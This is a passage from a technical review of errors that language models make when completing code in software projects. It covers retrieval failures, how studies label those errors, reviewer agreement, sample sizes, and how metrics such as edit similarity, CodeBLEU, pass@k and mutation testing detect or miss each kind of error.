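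They then examined 643 failures in which one of the other search methods had led to the right answer. In 71.5% of the Python cases and 75.1% of the Java cases, the search had found the needed snippet but ranked it too low, so the definition was missing from the prompt. The main reason was that common words such as `init`, `config` and `run` gave irrelevant snippets high scores.

Other failures came from how the snippets were combined. Two searches could return overlapping parts of the same file, which wasted space, and code that used a variable could come before the code that defined it. Wang and colleagues first changed the ranking so that common words counted for less, which raised exact matches only from 38.6% to 39.1%. Merging overlapping and neighbouring snippets raised them to 42.3%. Merging restores the original order of the code and frees space for other snippets, so the gain doesn't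 measure the effect of order alone.

Extra snippets can also make good context worse. In the SpecAgent experiments, adding BM25 snippets to the context the agent had prepared lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 27.9% to 25.1%. When the weaker Qwen3-Coder prepared the context, the same addition raised the rate from 20.2% to 20.7%. BM25 snippets seem to help when the existing context is poor and to distract the model when it is good, although the half-point gain could be chance.

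Many current models can read a whole small project at once, but none of the experiments in this section tested whether longer context windows solve these problems. Dai and colleagues limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and Wang and colleagues limited retrieved code to 4,096, although their models accept far more. A longer window should make absent context rarer, and the 2024 results suggest that all but the smallest models benefit. But similar functions in the project could still mislead the model, and it would still have to use the right definition when given it.

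### Which errors follow from which condition

The table combines the four conditions with the three kinds of error and a fourth, wrong arguments. A call such as `RATES.lookup(region)` belongs to the fourth kind because it calls a real method and has no missing import. `total` again stands for `subtotal * (1 + rate)`.

Researchers have documented logic errors when context is absent or unused, invented names and wrong arguments when it is misleading, and wrong arguments when it is outdated. The other cells in the table are constructed from the definitions, and none of the studies counted how often each combination occurs.

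| Context condition | Non-existent reference | Missing dependency | Wrong arguments | Logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)`, a guess | `round(total, 2)`, if the shop sold only in euros | `RATES.lookup(region)`, a guess | `round(total, 2)` on a bill in yen |
| Misleading | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)`, copied from the shipping code | `get_currency_precision(currency)`, copied without its import | `RATES.lookup(on_date, region)`, in the order that a similar table uses | `truncate_amount(total, currency)`, copied from another calculation |
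| Outdated | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)`, if `lookup` used to have that name | `round_amount(total, currency)` without an import, if the function used to be in `invoice.py` | `RATES.lookup(region)`, from before the commit | `subtotal * (1 + rate / 100)`, if the table used to store 20 instead of 0.2 |
| Unused | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)`, with `lookup` in the prompt | `round_amount(total, currency)` without an import, with `money.py` in the prompt | `RATES.lookup(region)`, with both versions in the prompt | `round(total, 2)` on a bill in yen, with `round_amount` in the prompt |

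## What developers find when they review and label completions

The 52% share of logic errors at WeChat comes from a survey in which developers read completions and ticked what was wrong with them. Yang and colleagues ran the survey at the end of a much larger retrieval experiment, which produced the completions.

### The retrieval experiment at WeChat

Three senior developers chose 100 C++ functions from the code that runs WeChat. The functions cover seven areas, including remote calls, data storage and message queues. For each function, the developers selected the surrounding code and comments that a model would see, and they checked each other's choices. This took three weeks. The models then had to write the functions.

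The snippets came from 1,669 internal projects. Nested includes, macros and the long files that Protocol Buffers generates make C++ code awkward to search. The researchers followed the included files, stored every function and class as a separate entry, rewrote macros as functions, and kept the original message descriptions instead of the generated code.

The study covered 26 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the largest, DeepSeek-V3. CodeBLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a completion resembles the reference (the next section gives its formula).

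| Added to the prompt | CodeBLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.23 | 54.85 |
| Function declarations | 37.51 | 58.63 |
| Class definitions | 37.74 | 57.53 |
| Message definitions | 39.04 | 58.54 |
| Function definitions | 42.24 | 61.75 |
| Similar functions, found by shared words (BM25) | 55.14 | 68.55 |
| Similar functions, found by embeddings (GTE-Qwen) | 60.28 | 73.11 |
| Similar functions, found in both ways | 63.62 | 75.26 |

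Showing the model similar functions raised CodeBLEU by up to 28 points, while showing it definitions raised the score by at most 7. Part of this gap probably arises because CodeBLEU rewards matching wording, and a similar function shows the model how WeChat's programmers usually write such code. A definition may correct only one call, which changes a few characters. The table therefore doesn't show that similar functions prevent more errors than definitions do.

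A gain this large could also mean that the search returned the answers. Yang and colleagues removed duplicate snippets, but they don't say whether they removed the 100 test functions from the collection. One of their tests suggests the answers weren't there. They repeated the search with the complete reference function as the query, so BM25 should have found any exact copy. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 63.63, and it would have scored close to 100 if it could have copied the answers.

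The researchers conclude that retrieval consistently helps, but it lowered some models' scores. CodeLlama-70B scored 22.50 without retrieval, 16.26 with GTE-Qwen's snippets and 11.60 with function definitions. DeepSeek-Coder-7B rose from 33.24 to 44.44 with GTE-Qwen's snippets, then fell to 29.63 when the researchers added BM25's snippets.

### The survey

For the survey, Yang and colleagues picked 52 examples at random. Three models (Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) completed each example three times, using snippets from BM25, from GTE-Qwen and from both, for a total of 468 completions. Three developers from the same group, none of whom co-wrote the paper, rated completions on a website that also showed the surrounding code and the reference.

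The developers scored each completion from 1 to 5, where 1 meant serious errors and large differences from the original code, and 5 meant excellent quality and a near-perfect match. They could also mark three kinds of error: logic errors, missing external dependencies and references to non-existent functions. Completions based on both searches got the highest scores for all three models. About 52% of the errors were logic errors, and the mix of errors was similar for each model.

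The survey was meant to confirm that the gains in similarity scores matter to developers. But developers rated how closely each completion matched the original, so their ratings would partly agree with the similarity scores even if the gains didn't matter to them. In the shop example, a developer using this scale could mark down `subtotal + subtotal * rate` because the reference has `subtotal * (1 + rate)`. The researchers also chose the three models that did best with the combined search, which favours that search.

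The error labels have further problems:

- **No definitions.** The form offered "code logic errors", but the results call the category "Missing or Incorrect Logic". Missing logic could include a completion that stops after fetching the tax rate and never returns a total. It could also include one that leaves out the call to `round_amount`, which another developer might tick as a missing dependency.
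- **No way to check names.** Next to the reference `RATES.lookup(region, on_date)`, a developer can see that `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` is different, but not whether `get_rate` exists. A developer who assumes that it does would tick a logic error. Compiling the code would have settled this, but nobody compiled or ran it.
- **No other options.** The form has no box for a syntax error, a memory leak or a correct completion that merely differs from the reference.
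- **No count of errors and no measure of agreement.** The paper doesn't say how many errors the 52% refers to, whether one completion could have several, or how often the three developers agreed.
- **No hidden labels, as far as the paper shows.** The raters came from the team that built the system. If the website showed which search method had produced a completion, their expectations could have influenced the scores.

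Every completion in the survey had retrieved code in its prompt. Retrieval probably removes some invented names, which alone would raise the share of logic errors. Measuring this effect would require completing the same 52 examples without retrieval. The 52% therefore describes the errors that remained when strong open models had similar code to imitate.

### Four other sets of labels

Other researchers have sorted wrong completions into more categories. In 2024, Zhang, Li and colleagues, who tested the pruning of project files, took 200 wrong completions from each of their six models. The prompts contained as much of the project as would fit. They counted a completion as wrong if it didn't match the reference exactly, and they found eight kinds:

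| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Non-existent method call | `session.generate`, where the project has `session.respond_multi` |
| Improper method | `llp.Transformer`, a real class, instead of `llp.Geometric` |
| Missing method call | Several other calls that do the job of `query.paginate` |
| Wrong parameter value | `smc_steer(model, 8, 3)` instead of `smc_steer(model, 4, 4)` |
| Redundant content | The right condition, followed by irrelevant code |
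| Partial content | Only the first half of a condition |
| Incorrect content | Code unrelated to the task |
| Exact match error | A log message that begins with "Closing" instead of "closing" |

The last category consists of acceptable completions that the exact-match test rejected. The parameter values labeled wrong may not be errors either, because nothing in the surrounding code in that example favors 4 and 4 over 8 and 3.

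In a 2024 study of hallucinations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had six models write ten solutions for each of 230 Python tasks from real projects. Two of the researchers compared a tenth of the solutions with the reference solutions and drew up the categories. Three volunteers, with between four and more than ten years of Python experience, labelled the rest. A solution could have several labels.

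| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement violation | 36.66% | Ignores the time zone that the task asked for |
| API knowledge conflict | 20.41% | `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` |
| Non-code resource conflict | 12.36% | Opens a file in a folder that doesn't exist |
| Dependency conflict | 11.26% | Calls an invented project function |
| Background knowledge conflict | 8.82% | Creates the wrong files for a storage standard |
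| Non-functional requirement violation | 6.86% | Reads a file with an unsafe function |
| Library knowledge conflict | 2.68% | Uses an asynchronous framework for ordinary caching |
| Environment conflict | 0.94% | Uses a package that isn't available |

Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so the shares don't describe current tools.

*Language Models for Code Completion* (Izadi, Katzy and colleagues, 2024) studies completions that developers requested during their own work through Code4Me, an editor extension that offered suggestions from three small models. More than 1,200 people used it between June 2022 and July 2023, and 168 of them let the researchers see their code. The researchers recorded what the line looked like 30 seconds after each suggestion and used that as the reference. Four of the researchers then examined 1,690 requests and assigned 8,312 labels of 18 kinds.

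They attributed 66.3% of the labels to the models, 24.4% to the way people used the models, and 9.3% to developers who overrode a usable suggestion. These are some of the larger categories:

| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 1,435 |
| Request in the middle of a word or operator | 1,173 |
| Wrong function | 1,162 |
| Wrong literal, such as a number or text | 1,130 |
| Wrong number of parameters | 613 |
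| Correct but not accepted | 605 |
| Insufficient context | 482 |
| Wrong semantics | 352 |

Some of these labels describe causes instead of visible mistakes. For example, one developer had typed `if a % 2 =` and was about to type the second equals sign. Two models wrote `0:` and the third wrote `1:`. The visible error is invalid syntax, and the cause is that the completion was requested in the middle of an operator. The label "insufficient context" also describes a cause. All three models were given only the current file, and in 482 cases the researchers judged that it held too little information.

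The 605 suggestions that were "correct but not accepted" matched the developer's final line exactly. In 163 of these cases, two of the models couldn't take into account the code to the right of the cursor, so accepting the suggestion might have overwritten or duplicated that code. Developers may also have typed the line themselves or taken the same suggestion from another tool. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of correctness. Accepted completions can also be wrong, and in 54 cases the developer accepted a suggestion and then changed it.

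The most recent of these label sets comes from Borghoff, Minas and Schopp (2025), in *Learning to Code with Context*. They tested a chat assistant on a Battleship game that their students extend in a Java course. The assistant could search the project's documents and open its files. They ran it 42 times, with six models and various settings, asking it to add either 3D ship models or background music. They sorted the defects into twelve categories.

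One model referred to code that didn't exist in 14 of the 15 configurations tested. The other frequent defect was a missing resource entry. To add a switch for the music, the model has to create the switch and add its caption to a separate file of texts. Nearly every model left out the caption, although, according to the logs, the assistant had retrieved the relevant information. This unused context led to a missing dependency outside the code.

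Borghoff and colleagues didn't count an invented name as an error if the model corrected it after being told to open the right file. That makes sense for a chat, where the user can reply, but a completion at the cursor gets no second attempt, so the invented name would count as an error there. The researchers ran each configuration only once and labelled the results by hand, and they acknowledge that this leaves room for bias.

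### The categories compared with the three labels

The table sorts the categories from these studies under the three labels on the WeChat form. Some categories appear twice because they combine different kinds of error.

| Study | Non-existent reference | Missing dependency | Logic error | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Non-existent method call | Missing method call, if the result is the same | Improper method, wrong parameter value, partial content, incorrect content | Redundant content, exact match error |
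| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Dependency conflict (undefined names), API knowledge conflict (invented parameters) | Dependency conflict (missing imports), environment conflict | Functional requirement violation, background and library knowledge conflicts, most API knowledge conflicts, non-code resource conflict | Non-functional requirement violation |
| Izadi and colleagues | Wrong function, variable or type, if the name doesn't exist | No category | Wrong semantics, wrong literal, and wrong function or variable if the name exists | Wrong number of parameters, faulty syntax, repetition, request in mid-word, correct but not accepted |
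| Borghoff and colleagues | Hallucination | Missing resource entry, integration omission | Task misunderstanding, insufficient robustness | Duplicate declaration, code duplication, tool misuse |

Applying these definitions to the shop shows how much the label depends on the study. `total` again stands for `subtotal * (1 + rate)`.

| Completion | WeChat form | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Izadi and colleagues |
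|---|---|---|---|---|
| `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` | Non-existent function | Non-existent method call | Dependency conflict | Wrong function |
| `round_amount(total, currency)`, without the import | Missing dependency | No error | Dependency conflict | No error |
| `round(total, 2)` on a bill in yen | Logic error or missing dependency | Missing method call | Functional requirement violation | Wrong function |
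| `truncate_amount(total, currency)` | Logic error | Improper method | Functional requirement violation | Wrong function |

Izadi and colleagues would give the same label to an invented method, an ignored project function and an unsuitable one. Two of the studies would not detect the missing import because the completed line is identical to the reference.

### How the categories change the shares

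Functional requirement violations alone make up 37% of the labels in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. On a form with only the three WeChat labels, more categories would fall under logic. If raters ticked "logic" for everything except dependency and environment conflicts, its share would be 88%. The share varies even more in the study by Izadi and colleagues, where "wrong semantics" makes up 4% of the labels, but adding wrong variables, functions, literals, types and numbers of parameters would bring the total to 58%.

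A program can assign the labels instead of a person. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) checked one million generated Python function bodies without running them. The most common errors were undefined names and unused variables. This kind of check has no category for logic errors.

The unit of counting also matters. Suppose that developers review 100 wrong completions in the shop:

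- 40 have only a logic error.
- 30 have a logic error and a non-existent reference.
- 30 have only a missing dependency.

If the developers tick every error they see in the 100 completions, 70 of their 130 ticks are for logic errors. Logic errors then make up 54% of the ticks but appear in 70% of the completions. If each completion gets only one label and an invented name takes precedence over a logic error, the share falls to 40%. The WeChat paper doesn't say which method it used, so its 52% could have been calculated in any of these ways.

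The same effect appears in real data from Code4Me. The 1,162 "wrong function" labels are 14% of all labels, but 23% of the roughly 5,070 completions had a wrong function. Those completions came from 1,690 requests, each of which produced one completion per model.

### Agreement between reviewers

If two developers label the same completions separately and often disagree, the labels depend heavily on who assigned them. The simplest measure is the share of completions that got the same label from both. This share overstates the agreement, since two people who ticked boxes at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

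$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give one label to the same 100 wrong completions from the shop. The rows show Ana's labels and the columns show Ben's:

| | Ben: logic | Ben: missing dependency | Ben: non-existent reference | Ana's total |
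|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: logic** | 44 | 6 | 2 | 52 |
| **Ana: missing dependency** | 10 | 12 | 3 | 25 |
| **Ana: non-existent reference** | 6 | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| **Ben's total** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 44 + 12 + 15 = 71 completions, so $p_o$ is 0.71. Ana ticks "logic" 52% of the time and Ben 60%, so they would both tick it by chance in 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2% of cases. The same calculation gives 5.0% for missing dependencies and 4.6% for non-existent references, so $p_e$ is 0.408:

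$$\kappa = \frac{0.71 - 0.408}{1 - 0.408} = 0.51$$

By a common convention, this is moderate agreement. Most of the disagreement is over missing dependencies. Ana found 25 and Ben found 20, but they agreed on only 12, probably because Ben labels some completions that ignore a project function as logic errors. A written rule for such cases would help more than asking both to be careful.

Reviewers can agree often just by chance. If two reviewers each labeled a random 90% of the completions "logic" and the rest "other", they would agree on about 82% of them, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0. With 17 labels, chance agreement is usually low, so the 55% agreement that Cuadron and Gupta found between two models is better than it sounds.

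Izadi and colleagues report 82.1% agreement between two of them who sorted requests by what the developer was doing: completing a line to its end, filling in part of a line, or changing existing code. About 48% of requests fell into the first group and 21% into the last, leaving 31% for the second. If both raters used the groups in these proportions, chance agreement would be 37% and kappa about 0.72. The researchers report no agreement figure for the failure labels. They discussed every conflict and kept at most two labels for each completion.

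Zhang, Wang and colleagues also settled disagreements in meetings, and they list the lack of a formal agreement measure as a weakness. Discussion can improve the final labels, but it hides how unclear the definitions were. Raters should therefore calculate kappa before they discuss their labels.

A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If Ana and Ben both look only at the reference, both may tick "logic" for `RATES.get_rate` because neither has checked whether it exists.

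### How much a sample can show

Even perfect labels describe only the completions in the sample. If a share $p$ comes from $n$ independent errors, its 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share of 52%, this gives:

| Number of errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 42% to 62% |
| 200 | 45% to 59% |
| 400 | 47% to 57% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues labelled 200 errors for each model. That is too few to show reliably that logic errors are the majority, and comparisons between models are even less certain. A seven-point difference between two models, such as 52% and 45%, could easily be chance.

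The formula also assumes that each error is independent of the others, which wasn't the case at WeChat. Each of the 52 examples appeared up to nine times, with three models and three sets of snippets. If one function is hard because of an unusual rounding rule, all nine completions may get that rule wrong. A standard correction divides the number of errors by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of errors per function and $\rho$ is how strongly errors on the same function resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 52 functions produced 200 errors, so $m$ is 3.85, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The 200 errors then carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 41% and 63%. Reviewing one completion each for many functions gives more information than reviewing nine each for a few.

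### A labelling protocol

The problems above suggest a procedure for a team labelling its own completions. The team first draws a random sample that includes completions made without retrieval. Someone who won't be labelling then removes the names of the model and the search method and shuffles the completions, so that raters don't know which model or method produced each one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed the output of their six models for this reason, whereas Izadi and colleagues labelled one model at a time. Mixing in a few reference completions also helps, because it shows how often raters find errors in code that the developers accepted.

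At least two raters then label the completions separately. Each can search the project as it was at the time of the request and run the code. They use written definitions, with an example and a counterexample for each label. For a missing dependency, the example could be `round_amount` used without its import, and the counterexample could be the invented function `round_currency`.

For every completion, the rater answers the same questions in the same order:

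1. Does every name in the completion exist in the project or its installed libraries? If not, the label is "non-existent reference".
2. Does the completion have every import and declared package that it needs, and does it use the project's own functions where they would give the same result? If not, the label is "missing dependency".
3. Do the calls fit the current parameters? If not, the label is "wrong arguments".
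4. If someone repaired all of these errors, would some input still give a wrong result? If so, the label is "logic error", and the rater writes down the input and the standard that the result breaks.
5. If the completion has no error but doesn't match the reference, the label is "different but acceptable".

The rater answers all the questions even after finding an error, since otherwise an invented name would hide a logic error in the same completion. Suppose the model writes this, and nothing imports `round_amount`:

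```python
    rate = RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)
    return round_amount(subtotal * (1 - rate), currency)
```

A completion can have a non-existent reference, a missing dependency and a logic error at the same time. If the review form allows only one label, reviewers can record only one of these errors.

Raters should label each completion before they see the reference, then again while looking at it. The reference can show what the developer wanted, but it also draws attention to harmless differences. Keeping both sets of labels shows how often seeing the reference changes a rater's mind.

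Each question also needs a "cannot tell" option, because the rater may not be able to build the project, or may not know whether shops in a given country round each line of a bill. Without this option, raters tend to label such cases as logic errors. Suppose 200 completions are wrong: 90 have a logic error, 70 have only other errors, and for 40 the rater can't tell whether the logic is wrong. The share with a logic error is then between 45% and 65%, and reporting that range is more accurate than choosing one end.

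Before the main review, the raters label about 50 completions, calculate kappa separately for each label, and rewrite the definitions that caused disagreements. They then start on new completions. Izadi and colleagues revised their labels this way several times, going from 22 labels to 20 and then 18. When the raters disagree in the main review, a third person can decide, but the team should keep the original answers.

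Izadi and colleagues spent about 540 person-hours reviewing and labeling completions, including the work on definitions, or a little over six minutes per completion. Estimating an error type's share to within five percentage points takes about 384 independent errors. If one completion in three is wrong, a team has to review about 1,150 completions to find that many, which would take around 120 person-hours at the same rate. A smaller review can still be useful for finding common problems if the team publishes the number of completions and errors behind each percentage.

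## What similarity scores and tests reveal about errors

Labelling a completion by hand took Izadi and colleagues about six minutes, so most comparisons of completion tools rely on scores that a program can calculate, either by comparing the completion's text with the reference or by running the completed code. Companies that make these tools also count how often developers accept a suggestion and how much of it they keep. None of these measures identifies the error in a completion, and each misses or underrates some kinds of error.

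### Comparing the text with the reference

Exact match gives a completion 1 if its text is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements $d$ that turn the completion $\hat{y}$ into the reference $y$, and divides by the length of the longer one:

$$ES(\hat{y}, y) = 1 - \frac{d(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}$$

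The program can count characters or tokens. In this section a token is a whole name, number or symbol, as Python reads the line, and not one of the word pieces that a language model works with. The reference line `rate = RATES.lookup(region, on_date)` then has ten tokens, and the `return` line has thirteen. These are the scores for seven completions in the shop:

| Completion | Verdict | Edits | Edit similarity |
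|---|---|---|---|
| `return round_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)`, not imported | Missing dependency | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |
| `return round_amount(subtotal * (1 - rate), currency)` | Logic error | 1 of 13 | 0.92 |
| `rate = RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` | Non-existent reference | 1 of 10 | 0.90 |
| `return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)` | Logic error for yen | 2 of 13 | 0.85 |
| `rate = RATES.lookup(region)` | Outdated call | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
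| `return round_amount(subtotal + subtotal * rate, currency)` | Correct | 5 of 13 | 0.62 |
| `rate = RATES.lookup(on_date=on_date, region=region)` | Correct | 6 of 14 | 0.57 |

The two correct lines have the lowest scores, so any cutoff that accepts them also accepts all five errors. The call with keyword arguments scores 0.57 because it has four extra tokens and its arguments are in the other order, but neither difference changes the result.

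An invented name changes only one token, however wrong it is. Counting characters instead of tokens would lower the score of `get_rate` from 0.90 to 0.79, still well above the scores of both correct lines. The wrong tax calculation loses even less, because the whole error is one minus sign. The outdated call is missing two tokens, the comma and `on_date`, and a correct call that relied on a default value would be missing the same two. The completion with the missing import loses no points, and it is the only one of the seven that exact match counts as correct.

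These scores can still show which of two tools is better on average, because completions unrelated to the task score low. But the average can rise for reasons that have little to do with errors. Replacing `get_rate` with `lookup` raises the line's score by 0.10, while changing the keyword arguments to the developers' usual style raises it by 0.43 without fixing an error.

### The four parts of CodeBLEU

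Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to make the comparison more sensitive to how code works. Their score, which Yang and colleagues used for the WeChat functions, is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU} + \beta \cdot \text{BLEU}_{weight} + \gamma \cdot \text{Match}_{ast} + \delta \cdot \text{Match}_{df}$$

The weights are usually 0.25 each. The four parts measure different things:

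- **BLEU** comes from machine translation. It takes the runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the completion, calculates what share of each also occurs in the reference, and combines the four shares by a geometric mean. Completions shorter than the reference lose points.
- **Weighted BLEU** looks only at single tokens and counts keywords of the language, such as `return`, five times.
- **The syntax-tree match** parses both pieces of code into trees and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that the completion also has. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves of the trees first, because they want to compare structure and not naming.
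- **The data-flow match** records which variable each value comes from. It replaces the variables' names with numbers, so consistent renaming costs nothing.

In the line with `get_rate`, 9 of 10 single tokens match, as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.66. Removing the leaves of the syntax tree also removes the invented name, so the tree and the data flow match perfectly. They also match perfectly for the tax calculation, because the plus or minus sign is a leaf too.

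| Part | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` | `(1 - rate)` |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Weighted BLEU | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Syntax-tree match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **CodeBLEU, equal weights** | **0.89** | **0.93** |

The correct call with keyword arguments has a BLEU of 0.40 and a weighted BLEU of 0.71. Even with full marks for the other two parts, its score could not exceed 0.78. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which they found agreed best with human ratings. With those weights, the invented method scores 0.96 and the wrong tax calculation 0.97, because the two parts that ignore names and operators carry 80% of the weight.

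CodeBLEU detects some logic errors. In an example from the paper, a function returns `x` when it should return `y`. Its BLEU score is 95 out of 100 and its syntax tree matches that of the correct version, but its data flow differs. In the shop example, the data-flow part would detect a completion that returns `subtotal` instead of `total`.

The evidence for CodeBLEU is that its scores correlated with programmers' ratings at between 0.97 and 0.98 on three tasks. Recalculating these figures from the published averages shows that each correlation is based on only three or four systems. The correlations therefore show that CodeBLEU ranked a few systems much as programmers did, but not that it can tell a good completion from a bad one. On the task of fixing small bugs, exact match correlated even more closely with the ratings (0.999). *Out of the BLEU* (2022) points out that Ren and colleagues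 compared CodeBLEU only with BLEU and exact match.

### Running the project's tests

The pass rate is the share of completions that pass the project's tests. Because a model can answer differently each time, researchers usually draw several completions per task. If $c$ of $n$ completions pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen ones passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

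averaged over all tasks. With two correct completions out of five, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9. A developer who sees a single suggestion experiences pass@1.

*RepoMasterEval* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used both similarity scores and tests on 288 gaps in six GitHub projects. The best model on the Python tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, passed the tests 45% of the time but matched the developers' code exactly only 17% of the time. About three in five of its passing completions therefore differed from the developers' code.

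In the shop, a test with one item at 100 euros and 20% tax fails for `RATES.get_rate`, the missing import, the outdated call and the wrong tax calculation, and passes for both correct lines from the table. It therefore classifies six of the seven completions correctly. The seventh, `round(..., 2)`, is wrong but passes because the test uses euros.

The errors that tests catch depend on their inputs. Mutation testing measures how well tests catch errors by making small changes to the correct code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and running the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. The share of mutants that make a test fail is the mutation score. In the shop example, the 100-euro test catches a mutant that subtracts the tax (80 euros) and one that divides (83.33 euros). A mutant that leaves out the rounding still gives 120 euros and passes, so the score is two out of three.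 Adding a test with an item at 19.99 euros catches the third mutant, which returns 23.988 instead of 23.99.

Wu and colleagues applied this to the 1,105 tests of their six projects and then added 186 tests, which a language model helped to write:

| | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score with the original tests | 73.6% | 58.0% |
| Mutation score with the added tests | 84.5% | 68.2% |
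| Fall in the models' pass rates, in percentage points | 1.9 to 5.6 | 1.9 to 6.9 |

All ten models scored lower with the added tests. Depending on the model and language, between 5% and 26% of the completions that had passed the projects' original tests failed the new ones. These failures were mostly logic errors, since code that uses an invented name normally fails any test that runs it. The share of lines that the tests ran hardly changed (71% to 72% in Python), so a project's tests can run nearly all its code and still miss many errors. The original tests were weakest on boundary conditions and on statements that change shared data.

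The improved tests still missed almost a third of the TypeScript mutants. The 16 kinds of change that Wu and colleagues used to make mutants affect operators, constants, conditions and whole statements, but none swaps one function or variable for another, which is an error that models make. A test suite could catch every mutant and still accept `truncate_amount` in place of `round_amount`.

### What a failed test leaves open

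Each of the four wrong completions that fail the 100-euro test counts as one failure in the pass rate, whether Python stops with an error or the bill comes to 80 euros. A tool that invents 100 method names gets the same score as one that makes 100 mistakes in the tax calculation, although the first probably needs a better search and the second doesn't. A completion with several errors also counts as only one failure.

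A failure may not come from a coding error. GPT-4 passed only 20% of the Python tasks in *RepoMasterEval* and 5% of the TypeScript tasks, fewer than GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues found that it often added explanations to its answers or repeated the code before the cursor, back to the import lines, which caused syntax errors. Its pass rate mostly reflected this habit of chat models, so it was a poor measure of its knowledge of the project.

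### Correct completions and useful ones

The most detailed recent results come from *DevBench* (2026), by Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. They started from records of more than a billion completions that developers received. They sampled 50,000 cases, favouring those that developers had rejected or heavily edited, and sorted 3,000 of them by hand, which gave six types of task, such as calling a library correctly or extending a pattern. Because privacy rules prevented them from reusing the developers' code, they had three older language models write new examples of each type, which people then reviewed. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks in six programming languages, each with hidden tests.

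Nine models completed every task five times. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated each completion for relevance and helpfulness, without running it. The table shows the five models with the highest pass rates:

| Model | Pass@1 | Judge's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
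| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | between 4.9 and 7.5, depending on the language |

Mistral Medium 3.5 passed 32.1% of the time but got the highest rating, 9.22. The conference abstract of *DevBench* relates this gap to the difference developers see between "correct" and "useful" completions. An incorrect completion can still be useful if the developer has to change only one symbol. In one task, models had to write a function that compares two values of any type. DeepSeek's version used "and" where it needed "or", so it treated an empty list and an empty object as equal. Four of its five attempts failed the tests for this reason, although the rest of the function was sound.

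Code that passes its tests can also have a low similarity score. For a function that turns a title into a web address, DeepSeek used six search-and-replace steps where the reference used a loop. The two versions shared little text and had a similarity of only 0.12, but DeepSeek's passed every test.

Part of the gap comes from the judge's mistakes. Three people rated 450 of the completions, and the judge differed from their average by more than two points in 50 cases. In 31 of these the judge's rating was too high, and 19 of those completions contained a subtle logic error, such as a wrong variable or a boundary off by one. Mistral's C# completions passed none of the tests and had a text similarity of 0.00 to the references, which suggests empty or unreadable output, yet the judge rated them 9.26. Kumarappan and colleagues don't explain this mismatch, which casts doubt on the ratings for Mistral.

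The best pass rate of 43.5% doesn't mean that completion tools are wrong more than half the time, because the tasks imitate situations in which developers had often rejected suggestions. The hidden tests also cover special cases, and the published instructions for writing the tasks ask for at least one that the comments don't mention. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a function for chaining processing steps that worked for one, two or three steps but failed a hidden test that called it with none, which nothing in the visible code did. The nine models all date from April 2026 or earlier, and they are general models given a written instruction, not models trained to complete code at the cursor.

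*DevBench* also reveals little about errors that involve other files. Every task can be solved from the code around the cursor, so a model never needs a private method like `lookup`. If a completion imports a package that isn't installed, the test program installs it and tries again, which hides undeclared dependencies.

### What finished files hide

Most repository-level benchmarks remove a piece of code from a finished project and ask the model to restore it. *Codev-Bench* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) automates this with a program that removes a function's body, reruns the project's tests, and keeps the gap as a task if a test now fails. This check proves that a test runs the function, but not that the test would fail if the function contained a subtler error, such as a wrong tax rate.

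A benchmark that removes code from a finished project leaves the rest in place, including code that a developer would not have written yet. In the shop example, removing only the body of `invoice_total` leaves the import of `round_amount` behind. The completion then cannot fail because that import is missing, and the model is less likely to write `round(total, 2)` because the import shows that the project has its own rounding function.

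The leftover import also changes what the search finds. Without it, the definition of `lookup` has a higher Jaccard index than that of `round_amount`, 0.23 to 0.15. The import adds the words `money` and `round_amount` to the query, which changes the scores to 3/15 = 0.20 for `lookup` and 3/14 = 0.21 for `round_amount`. If the prompt has room for only one snippet, it would include `lookup` in an editor and `round_amount` in the benchmark. A tool could therefore make different errors in the benchmark than in an editor.

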